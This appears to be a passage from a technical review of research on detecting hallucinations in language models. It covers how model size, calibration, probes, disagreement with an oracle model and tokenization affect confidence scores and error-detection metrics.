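Carmichael has revised *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (2026) several times. The version posted on 23 April added the Pythia suite and changed "Predicts" in the title to "Determines". It reported that model family accounted for 92 percent of the variance in observability across 13 models (p = 0.006). In the later text, the corresponding test gives p = 0.053, or 0.125 without GPT-2, and the interval for the share of variance runs from 29 to 98 percent. Carmichael now calls the comparisons between families sensitivity checks and bases the causal claim on Pythia alone. The two main weaknesses of the Pythia evidence are that depth is confounded with head count and that there are few training runs.

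No other group appears to have published a replication by December 2026, although the code and results are public. The closest independent evidence comes from probes with other targets, and their results don't follow Carmichael's ranking of models. *Grounding Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.785 for detecting hallucinations from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.778 for Qwen 2.5 7B, even though Qwen's observability is nearly three times as high. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a hallucination probe scores 0.726 on Pythia 1.4B but only 0.583 on Pythia 160M, which has the highest observability in the suite.

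Both results are scores before any control for confidence, and a probe can do well by picking up confidence, so neither directly contradicts Carmichael. Still, they mean that a low observability score is a poor reason to expect a hallucination probe to fail, which matters to anyone choosing a model by this measure. The layout claim could next be tested with little compute and no training, because the deduplicated copies of the other seven Pythia sizes are public. If Carmichael is right, only the 410M copy should score near 0.10.

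## Model size

A larger model usually makes fewer errors, which changes a detector's scores even if the detector works no better. It helps to separate how many errors a model makes, how well a detector ranks them above correct answers, and how many the detector misses. For example, if a small model gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong and a detector catches half of those errors, 300 go undetected. If a large model gets only 200 wrong and the same detector catches 40 percent of them, 120 go undetected, even though the large model's errors are harder to detect. Papers that seem to disagree about the effect of size have often measured different quantities.

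### Calibration

In Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, ECE grew with capacity. Early results for language models showed the opposite. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four Anthropic models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The models shared a training setup and were each trained on 850 billion tokens, so they differed almost only in size. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, larger models assigned better-calibrated probabilities to the letters. The researchers also asked each model for the probability that its own proposed answer was true, and most measures of this self-evaluation also improved with size.

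Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) made the broadest later comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, testing 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and physics. In a single prompt, they asked the model for a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told it to hedge its wording if it was unsure. They took three confidence scores from each response: the average token probability, the stated number, and a second model's rating of how sure the wording sounded. For Alibaba's Qwen3 series, they also drew ten more answers per question and measured how many agreed with the first.

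The Qwen3 models are the most useful part for isolating size, because their developer trained them under similar conditions. These are the results for the instruction-tuned versions, leaving out the one mixture-of-experts model:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE, stated number | ECE, agreement | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.248 | 0.663 | 0.334 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.628 |
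| 1.7B | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.299 | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.698 |
| 4B | 0.529 | 0.370 | 0.258 | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 0.587 | 0.320 | 0.226 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 0.632 | 0.266 | 0.178 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.768 |
| 32B | 0.697 | 0.228 | 0.082 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.817 |

ECE falls at every step, but for the stated number this doesn't mean that larger models judge themselves better. If a model is overconfident in every confidence group, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy:

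mean confidence = accuracy + ECE

For the stated number, this sum is 0.91 for the 0.6B model, 0.93 for the 32B model, and close to 0.90 for the sizes in between. Stated confidence is about 90 percent whatever the model's size, and ECE falls because accuracy rises towards that figure. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern from direct measurement, with a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and task tested.

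Because confidence is nearly fixed, the amount of correction a model needs depends largely on the task. In the same tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC, a set of school science questions, but 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Fitting the temperature on ARC would leave the model badly overconfident on TruthfulQA, and a larger model wouldn't fix that.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates calibration from accuracy by comparing three model sizes on 1,436 MMLU-Pro questions that all three got right or all three got wrong, so their accuracy is the same. The larger models had worse Brier scores, meaning a larger average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). But the selection probably biases the comparison against the largest model. It excludes questions that the largest model got right and a smaller one got wrong,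 so even a perfectly calibrated large model could look overconfident on the rest. The test therefore doesn't show that larger models are worse calibrated on ordinary questions.

Other comparisons find that larger models do better on average, with many exceptions. *BAS* (2026), which covers twelve models, finds that confidence tends to become more reliable with size. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how confidence holds up when a prompt is reworded. It finds a mild improvement with size that varies with the model and the method of estimating confidence.

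As models grow, ranking improves less steadily than ECE. In the Qwen3 table, the AUROC of stated confidence stops rising after 8B, and the token-probability score is barely better at 8B than at 0.6B. Only agreement between samples clearly still improves at 32B. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that small and large models ranked their own answers about equally well. The most accurate of its five model configurations wasn't the best at ranking its own errors on any of the three datasets.

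The scores for the smallest Qwen3 model also need some caution because Tao and colleagues discarded responses that didn't follow the required format, which removed up to 5,000 of the 0.6B model's answers. They showed that random subsets of half the questions give stable results, but the discarded answers weren't random. Formatting also explains why the score based on hedged wording seems to favour small models, with an AUROC of 0.763 at 0.6B and 0.705 at 32B. Small models often ignored the instructions, the judging model rated those responses as unsure, and many of them were wrong.

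The effect of instruction tuning depends on the confidence score used. Kadavath and colleagues found that the letter probabilities of models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but that adjusting the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. This suggests the training had mostly changed the scale of the logits. Tao and colleagues report the opposite effect, with tuned Qwen3 models having lower ECE and higher AUROC than untuned ones on all three scores.

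These results don't necessarily conflict, because Tao and colleagues average token probabilities over the whole response, including the explanation. That average depends heavily on how predictable the wording is, whereas the letter probabilities reflect only the choice of answer. Tuned models are also better at following instructions to state a number or hedge, which may explain part of the gain.

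### Probes in small models

For *Detection Without Correction*, researchers asked seven models 500 TriviaQA questions each and trained linear probes to separate right answers from wrong ones. They read hidden states at five positions, starting at position zero, where the model has processed the question but hasn't yet written anything. The paper concludes that models under 400 million parameters have no reliable hallucination signal and that one emerges between about 400 million and 1.5 billion:

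| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Probe AUROC, position zero | Probe AUROC, best position | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 13.2% | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 160M | 9.6% | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 410M | 21.0% | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 29.3% | 0.705 at best, 0.658 at zero | 0.705 | 0.730 |
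| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7B | 64.1% | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

GPT-2 Small, the smallest model in the table, doesn't fit that conclusion. Its best probe has an AUROC of 0.677, higher than the best probes on both 7B-scale models. With the 66 questions it answered correctly, a useless detector's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.677 is unlikely to be luck. Only Pythia 160M scores near chance, and it got just 48 questions right, so each probe had very few correct answers to learn from. The results support a weak or absent signal in one small model, but not a threshold at 400 million parameters.

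Size has a clearer effect on how well the output probabilities detect errors. Within Pythia, the AUROC of plain confidence rises from 0.575 to 0.761 as the models grow, while that of the best probe peaks at 1.4B and then drops. Confidence outperforms the probe in all five models from 410M upwards. The gap is widest for Pythia 6.9B, at 0.101 in the results table, although the abstract gives 0.157.

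A probe can flag a likely error before the model starts to answer, which output confidence cannot do. Probes on three of the larger models scored higher at position zero than at the last position, but the evidence is weak. The researchers count the smallest p-value, 0.012 for Pythia 1.4B, as significant, but a Holm–Bonferroni correction for seven tests requires about 0.007. Pythia 6.9B showed no difference, so the advantage doesn't grow steadily with size. The researchers also tried to correct errors by steering hidden states along the probe's direction, but none of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength corrected a wrong answer.

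Pythia 160M has the highest score in the suite on Carmichael's measure, which is compatible with the TriviaQA result because the two probes have different targets. Carmichael's probe predicts token loss in Wikipedia articles, which may need only simple cues about the next word. A TriviaQA probe has to detect whether the model has learned a particular fact. Pythia 160M has learned very few of these facts, so its hidden states may contain little that separates its few right answers from its wrong ones.

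Small models do better when the error is visible in the text they read. Checking a news summary against its source article takes much less stored knowledge than answering trivia. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) tests probes on a second model as it reads news summaries with claims the source article doesn't support. The probes' F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.78 with GPT-2 Small as the reader and 0.98 with Gemma-2-9B.

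Probe scores also depend on whether the errors are the model's own. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes on three models of about 7 billion parameters as the models read supplied texts, some factual and some hallucinated. The average AUROC was 0.952. For Qwen2.5-7B it was at least 0.94 on each of three datasets, whereas the best probe on the instruction-tuned version reached 0.671 on that version's own TriviaQA answers. The tasks differ too, but a model that reads supplied texts can recognise errors it would never make. When it writes its own answers, its knowledge has already prevented those errors, and the remaining ones are probably harder to detect.

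### Consistency checks

Agreement between samples improved steadily with size in the Qwen3 models, but a study of Microsoft's Phi-3 family seems to show no such trend. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that extracts the key facts from an answer, such as names and dates, and turns each into a question. The model answers these questions, and another model checks whether the new answers match the original facts. The last step flags a fact if the probabilities of the top five tokens suggest that the model is choosing almost evenly among them.

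Gupta and colleagues score the method with AUC-PR, the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of flags that are right) against recall (the share of errors caught). Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR has no fixed value for guessing. A random detector scores about the same as the error rate, so a model that makes more errors gives any detector a higher starting point:

| Phi-3 model | Natural Questions: AUC-PR (error rate) | HotpotQA: AUC-PR (error rate) | WebQA: AUC-PR (error rate) |
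|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8B | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.49) |
| 7B | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.74 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.46) |
| 13B | 0.71 (0.54) | 0.76 (0.64) | 0.65 (0.50) |

With three models and no error bars, there is modest evidence that the method improves between 3.8B and 7B, and no sign that it gets worse. On Natural Questions, its advantage over guessing grows from 0.04 at 3.8B to 0.15 at 7B and 0.17 at 13B. On HotpotQA, the advantage grows from 0.05 to 0.14 and then falls to 0.12, and on WebQA it hardly changes. Gupta and colleagues instead conclude that the method works about equally well at all three sizes, and the raw scores do look flat.

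### Disagreement with a stronger model

The main argument that size makes errors harder to detect comes from Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*. It compares a model with a stronger one, which Chakrabarti calls the oracle, usually a larger model from the same family. For each possible next token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the oracle's. Averaging δ over tokens drawn from the model gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

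E[δ] = Σ_x p_M(x) log(p_M(x) / p_O(x)) = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)

The mean square of any quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance. The squared disagreement therefore splits into

E[δ²] = KL(p_M ‖ p_O)² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the first term "squared bias" and the second "risk". The bias is the average disagreement, while the risk measures how much the disagreement varies across the tokens the model might choose.

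Suppose a model gives Hartford and New Haven a probability of 0.5 each. If the oracle does the same, δ is 0 for both, and so are the bias and the variance. If the oracle gives Hartford 0.9 and New Haven 0.1, δ is −0.59 for Hartford and 1.61 for New Haven. The squared bias is then 0.26 and the variance is 1.21. In both cases, the model outputs each city half the time, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Samples from the model aren't enough to calculate the variance, however many there are, because it depends on the oracle's probabilities.

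The same is true of the bias. Sampling reveals only one part of the formula, the model's own entropy H(p_M), which enters through the identity KL = H(p_M, p_O) − H(p_M). The other term, H(p_M, p_O), is the average surprisal of the model's tokens under the oracle.

A detector can be useful without calculating the variance exactly, as long as its score tends to rise when the variance does. Chakrabarti finds that entropy and variance jump together at the first unsupported claim in an answer, but entropy falls faster afterwards. In Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B, the jump in entropy halves within one token, while the jump in the standard deviation of δ takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. For a few tokens, the model's entropy therefore indicates confidence again, although its predictions still differ from the oracle's.

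An ordinary confident error can have high bias but low variance. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.99 and the oracle gives it 0.01, with the rest going to the same alternative in both cases, the decomposition gives a squared bias of 20.3 and a variance of 0.8. Sampling misses this error too.

Chakrabarti also reports that variance makes up a growing share of squared disagreement, from 31 percent in Qwen3-1.7B to 49 percent in Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-32B as the oracle. Both variance and squared bias shrink as the models get larger, but squared bias shrinks faster. This is partly arithmetic, because when two distributions are close, KL is about half the variance, so squared KL shrinks much faster than the variance does. In the Hartford example, variance is 82 percent of the total when the oracle's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 99 percent when they are 0.6 and 0.4. A larger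 model could therefore show the same trend just by agreeing more with its oracle, without any new kind of failure.

### Errors over a long answer

Chakrabarti's headline claim is that larger models become unreliable faster as they write. The models wrote long factual answers, and Claude, using web search, split these into separate claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported. A logistic model then estimated how the chance of an unsupported claim changes from the start of an answer to its end. Degradation is the rise relative to the starting rate:

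degradation = (rate at end − rate at start) / rate at start

The table gives Qwen3's results on FActScore biographies and LongFact++ open-domain prompts. The end rate can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | FActScore: start | Relative rise | End | LongFact++: start | Relative rise | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% |
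| 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% |

On FActScore, the 32B model's error rate more than triples over the course of an answer, while the 0.6B model's hardly changes. The 32B model is still far more accurate at the end, when about 45 percent of its claims are unsupported, compared with nearly 99 percent of the 0.6B model's.

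The relative measure also exaggerates the contrast, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. A model that starts with an error rate of 90.1 percent can get at most 11 percent worse in relative terms, while one that starts at 13.8 percent could get more than 600 percent worse. Chakrabarti's claim that degradation grows up to 39-fold comes from comparing these two models, 1.7B and 32B.

The slopes of the logistic model, measured in log-odds, don't have this ceiling. On FActScore they are 0.72, 0.82, 1.78, 1.12, 1.09 and 1.65 from the smallest model to the largest, so the 4B model declines most steeply. In an alternative linear fit, the 32B model starts at 20.3 percent and rises by 110 percent, which gives a similar end rate but halves the headline figure. In almost every model tested, answers get less reliable as they go on, but the evidence that this decline steepens steadily with size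 is weak.

The claim is better supported on WildHallucinations, which uses topics from real conversations with chatbots. Qwen3-1.7B starts at 65.6 percent unsupported claims and Qwen3-32B at 45.0 percent, but by the end the rates are about 88 and 85 percent, so the larger model loses most of its advantage. The exact pattern is uncertain because this test has only 48 topics and the 14B model ends at about 70 percent.

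### Follow-on errors and semantic entropy

A claim is more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. Chakrabarti measured this in answers that mix supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of topics the model knows nothing about. In Qwen3-0.6B, 80 percent of claims that followed an unsupported claim were unsupported, compared with 74 percent of those that followed a supported one. In Qwen3-8B, the rates were 50 and 29 percent. Both rates are lower in the larger model, but the ratio between them is higher, at 1.71 compared with 1.08.

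To test whether sampling catches these follow-on errors, Chakrabarti adapted semantic entropy to single claims. An entailment model checks whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the entropy over those three outcomes:

| Model | Semantic entropy, first unsupported claim | Semantic entropy, follow-on claims | Number of first claims | Number of follow-on claims |
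|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy is 28 to 34 percent lower on follow-on errors at every model size, so a fixed threshold would catch fewer of them. How many fewer is unknown because Chakrabarti doesn't give scores for supported claims. Without those scores, nobody can calculate an AUROC. If supported claims scored even lower than follow-on errors, the detector could still rank the errors above them.

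The adaptation may also cause some of the drop. If a model invents a detail that none of the other 25 answers mentions, the entailment model could mark every answer as neither supporting nor contradicting it. The entropy would then be zero, even though the lack of support is a reason to suspect the detail. A method that counts unsupported claims as suspect might avoid this problem.

Chakrabarti also tested whether the variance of δ contributes to the errors, by changing the model's token probabilities at points of strong disagreement to reduce the variance while keeping the mean fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent in six models. This is evidence that the disagreement measured by the variance helps cause the errors. However, the method needs the oracle's probabilities while the model generates text, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting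 for each model afterwards. The results are therefore an upper limit on what such a correction might achieve, and the method cannot be used as a detector with the smaller model alone.

### How many errors slip through

In a rough worst case based on Chakrabarti's counts, a sampling-based detector that caught every first unsupported claim but missed every follow-on claim would miss 4,588 errors from Qwen3-0.6B and 1,448 from Qwen3-8B. Follow-on claims also make up a smaller share of the larger model's errors, 69 percent compared with 86 percent.

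The benefit of a larger model depends on the kind of error. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests, most of which no correct program could satisfy as written. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, while others named a software package or feature that doesn't exist. On the mathematically impossible tasks, models with at most 7 billion parameters wrote ungrounded code 84 percent of the time, and models with at least 80 billion did so 32 percent of the time. For nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88 to 61 percent.

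The small models in this comparison date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026, so newer training may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and 120B are the pair that best isolates size, because they share a training recipe. Both wrote ungrounded code for 46 percent of the requests.

Dasu and colleagues classed 66 percent of the hallucinations across all the models as complete code with no caveat. The three models with the lowest error rates added a warning to 29 percent of their hallucinations, compared with 4 percent for the two oldest models, but one of those three has only 31 billion parameters. For invented JavaScript and Rust packages, even the group of largest models fabricated an answer 85 percent of the time. Looking up the package name in a public registry would catch many of these errors whatever the model's size, but not those where a model attaches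 the invented name to ordinary working code.

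## Tokenization

Two models of the same size can assign different probabilities to the same answer because their tokenizers split it differently. Most confidence scores are calculated from token probabilities, so the split can change a score even when the model's uncertainty is the same. The split also determines how many hidden states an answer has, and therefore the positions where a probe can read them.

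### How a tokenizer splits text

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a sample of text. It adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, replaces the pair with that token throughout the sample, and counts again. If "a" followed by "r" is the most common pair, "ar" becomes a token, and a later merge may produce "art". The designer chooses the number of merges in advance, which sets the vocabulary size. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several pieces.

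Most tokenizers first split text into chunks, usually words, and no token can span two chunks. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "New York", which can't become a single token under this rule however common it is. A space usually belongs to the word after it, so many vocabularies have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a leading space. Some tokenizers split numbers into single digits, while GPT-4's takes three digits at a time, turning 1337 into 133 and 7. The vocabularies of the 14 tokenizers in *TokSuite* range from 259 tokens, for ByT5, a model that reads raw bytes, to more than 256,000.

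### Confidence over several tokens

Suppose one model writes "Hartford" as a single token with probability 0.6. Another writes it as three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.98 and 0.98. Both models are about equally unsure, because nearly all the doubt is in the first token and the rest is little more than spelling. Length-normalized confidence, the per-token average that Farquhar and colleagues use, nevertheless differs a lot between them:

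length-normalized confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

| Score for "Hartford" | One token | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | 0.600 | 0.576 |
| Normalized by tokens | 0.600 | 0.832 |
| Normalized by bytes (8 letters) | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Length normalization can also rank a single model's answers in the wrong order. If the answer to another question is one token with probability 0.7, it is more probable than the three-token "Hartford", but its length-normalized confidence is lower. The score favors names that split into many tokens because the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. A detector using this score would therefore flag the one-token answer before "Hartford".

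The plain product of token probabilities has no such bonus, but it penalizes long answers. *TokUR* (2025) also penalizes them, because it adds up uncertainty over all the tokens in a response. Two extra tokens, each with probability 0.98, add only 0.04 nats of surprisal, while a second sentence may add several nats.

Dividing by bytes nearly removes the difference in the example, since the spelling has eight bytes however the tokenizer splits it. Many researchers therefore treat loss per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested this idea on models that had learned nothing and gave every token in the vocabulary V the same probability. Their loss is

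bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log₂ |V|

A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, the loss was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, even though no model had learned more than the others. Vocabulary size doesn't affect the ranking of answers from one model, but a per-byte threshold chosen for one model may be wrong for another with a different tokenizer.

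### The same string with a different vocabulary

A model can usually produce a string in several ways, for example "hello" as one token or as "he" and "llo". The exact probability of a string s is the sum over every token sequence v that spells it:

p(s) = Σ p(v), over all v whose pieces join to form s

An eight-letter name can be split into tokens in up to 2⁷ = 128 ways. Confidence scores normally use only the probability of the token sequence the model generated. For a perfectly trained model, this would equal the name's total probability, because the tokenizer always splits a given training string the same way and the other sequences never occur. For real models, the sum over all the sequences can be approximated efficiently.

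Even an exact sum doesn't remove the tokenizer's influence, because the vocabulary also affects what the model learns. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a string's probability depends on whether it has its own token. Comparing strings inside the vocabulary with those outside it would be misleading, because the ones inside are more common, and training a second model for every token would take too much compute.

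The researchers used a regression-discontinuity design to estimate how including a string in the vocabulary affects its log-probability. BPE adds tokens in a fixed order, so the cut-off for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is arbitrary, and the strings just before it closely resemble those just after it. They fitted the trend in log-probability on each side, using a window of 5,000 candidates around the cut-off. The jump between the two trends at the cut-off estimates the effect.

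In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for those just outside. The gap of 2.88 nats, which would be zero in an ideal model, means that having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable.

The gap was large at the start of training, fell sharply by step 2,000, and then slowly grew again while the model's predictions improved. It was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 than with 32,000, perhaps because strings near the 8,000 cut-off are more common and get more training. Increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 128,000 made little difference. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7, almost the same as with 340 million.

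In error detection, the direction of the bias depends on how the score treats length. A string near the cut-off but outside the vocabulary typically takes two tokens, so its average log-probability of −10.60 becomes −5.30 per token, which is higher than the −7.72 for a string in the vocabulary. The product of the token probabilities therefore penalizes the split string, while length normalization favours it. Lesci and colleagues didn't test whether either effect makes errors harder to find, and their models were small and trained only on English.

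Schaeffer and Koyejo come closer to answering that question. They split the probability of an exact answer into three factors:

p(answer) = P(allowed form) × P(this option, given an allowed form) × P(this wording, given the option)

Only the middle factor depends on which option the model prefers. It was measured on four multiple-choice benchmarks in 49 released models, drawn from two collections whose models differ mainly in their tokenizers. Scoring each benchmark once on the option letter and once on the answer text gave 16 comparisons across the two collections. In all 16, the middle factor accounted for less than half of the variation in loss per byte between tokenizers. On answer text, its share was between 3 and 46 percent.

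When two tokenizers give different raw probabilities, most of the difference may concern the form of the answer. Dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options removes that part. The letter results are weaker evidence about the effect on confidence, because every model performed at chance on that task and had almost no knowledge that could show up in the middle factor.

### A space before the answer letter

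Some effects that look like tokenizer effects come from how an experimenter writes the prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end with "Answer:", and the experimenter compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The experimenter can end the prompt with a space and score the token "D", or leave out the space and score the token " D", which includes it. The finished text looks the same either way, but "D" and " D" are different tokens in Llama 3.1.

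*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two formats in 15 models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects. These are some of the ECE results, in percent:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space joined to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 12.00 | 4.05 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.88 | 3.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 20.34 | 20.36 |
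| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.91 | 4.87 |

Joining the space to the letter lowered ECE in 12 of the 15 models, significantly in 10. The paper highlights Gemma 3 4B, whose calibration improved about fourfold, though Llama 3.1 8B improved fivefold. Accuracy rose in every model, but by at most 2.5 percentage points on MMLU. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose by 1.7 points while its ECE fell by 5.7 points, so fewer errors can't explain most of the improvement.

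The likely reason is that the tokenizer produces the joined token when it processes the whole line. A prompt that ends with the space and the letter as separate tokens contains a sequence that was rare in the model's training data. Lesci and colleagues describe this kind of mismatch as a misuse of the tokenizer, not a bias in it.

The pattern held for Llama 3.1 8B in five other languages, including Hindi (6.4 to 2.1) and Chinese (7.2 to 2.1), and on most of five other datasets. It also held when the model reasoned before answering, and ECE fell from 6.36 to 3.75. When the labels were numbers, the two formats gave identical results because Llama's tokenizer always separates the space from the digit.

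The experiment shows that a space in the prompt can account for a difference of several points of ECE between two models, so a comparison of architectures has to rule this out first. It doesn't show which tokenizer is best for error detection, because the tokenizer and the model's weights stayed the same throughout. It also measured calibration, not how well confidence ranks errors, and fitting a separate temperature for each prompt format might reduce the difference.

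### What comparing meanings protects against

The discrete variant of semantic entropy avoids much of this because it counts "Hartford" as one answer whether it has one token or three. It also ignores differences in wording, the third factor in Schaeffer and Koyejo's formula. The variant that weights answers by probability avoids less of it if it uses length-normalized probabilities.

Temperature, which mattered a lot in the tests by Lamb and colleagues, can make the probabilities of a model's answers depend on the tokenizer, because it acts on single tokens rather than whole answers. Suppose a model gives Hartford a probability of 0.4 and Harrisburg and New Haven 0.3 each. If each name is one token, a temperature of 0.5 raises Hartford to 0.47 and lowers New Haven to 0.26. If Hartford and Harrisburg both start with the token "Har", that token has probability 0.7, and the temperature sharpens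 two choices, first between "Har" and New Haven and then between Hartford and Harrisburg. Hartford rises to 0.54 and New Haven falls to 0.16. At temperature 1, the two tokenizers give the same result.

Grouping by meaning also can't correct a bias in the model. If the model is less likely to produce a name because the name lacks its own token, the name's count will be lower too.

### Which token to read

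A probe reads the hidden state at one token position, or combines several positions by some rule. Orgad and colleagues got good results from the token that completes the answer. That token is easy to find when "Hartford" is a single token, but when the tokenizer splits it into "Hart" and "ford", the hidden state at "Hart" is computed before the model generates "ford". Comparing two models at the same token number may therefore mean comparing a complete answer with a partial one, so it is safer to match positions by the text they complete.

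Ji and colleagues apply their probe to the last token of the question, before the model produces an answer, so the spelling of the answer doesn't matter. The tokenizer still affects how the model processes the question, and the probe can't use information that emerges only when the model produces an answer.

Detecting hallucinations token by token is harder. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) studied answers from three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The entropy of the next-token distribution separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from correct tokens with an AUROC near 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, every probability-based signal tested had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

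Once the model has written "New", it may predict "Haven" easily even though the answer is wrong. This is a token-level version of the fall in entropy that Chakrabarti found after a first unsupported claim. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so entropy hardly helped for most hallucinated tokens. The first-token result also varied a lot between responses, so using a single threshold is risky.

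Splitting text more finely probably lowers the AUROC over all hallucinated tokens, which is the average of the values at each position, weighted by the number of tokens. If the first token scores 0.80 and the rest 0.52, a seven-token passage averages 0.56. The same passage split into 14 tokens averages 0.54, even though the detector finds the start equally well. Snel and Oh didn't separate tokens that finish a word from those that start a new one, so it isn't clear how much of the drop after the first token comes from tokens that only finish a word.

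One remedy is to score whole words and use evidence from earlier words to score later ones. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) sums the log-probabilities of each word's tokens, then combines the sums with features of the text and checks against the source document. In the RAGTruth dataset, a word that follows a hallucinated word is also hallucinated 90 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent after a correct word. A recurrent network that reads the whole sequence reached an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for logistic regression applied to the same features one word at a time.

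Part of that gain comes from the recurrent network's greater capacity, since a network of similar size without access to neighbouring words reached 0.765. The recurrent network also processes the text in both directions, so it needs the finished text and can't stop an error as the model writes it.

### Bytes and numbers

Byte-level models are an extreme case, because even a short word takes several steps. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and subword models with about 1 billion parameters and compared how the loss is spread over text. For the subword model, they divided each token's loss evenly among its bytes.

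| Share of text bytes | Byte model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss below 0.1 bits | 56.6% | 16.3% |
| Loss above 4 bits | 7.4% | 2.4% |

The byte model's predictions are nearly certain for most bytes and very uncertain for a few, mainly near the boundaries of word-like units. Averaging its losses over the spans of subword tokens produced a distribution that closely matched the subword model's. Most of the difference between the two models' loss distributions therefore comes from how the losses are grouped, not from how well the models predict the text.

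The byte-model study didn't test an error detector, but its results suggest that averaging confidence over bytes would hide a doubtful choice among many easy ones, and that a detector for a byte model should combine bytes into words first. The comparison also changed more than the tokenizer, since the byte model used a different training method and extra features for groups of bytes. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) points out that changing the tokenizer also changes sequence length, the number of vocabulary parameters and how computation is spread over the text.

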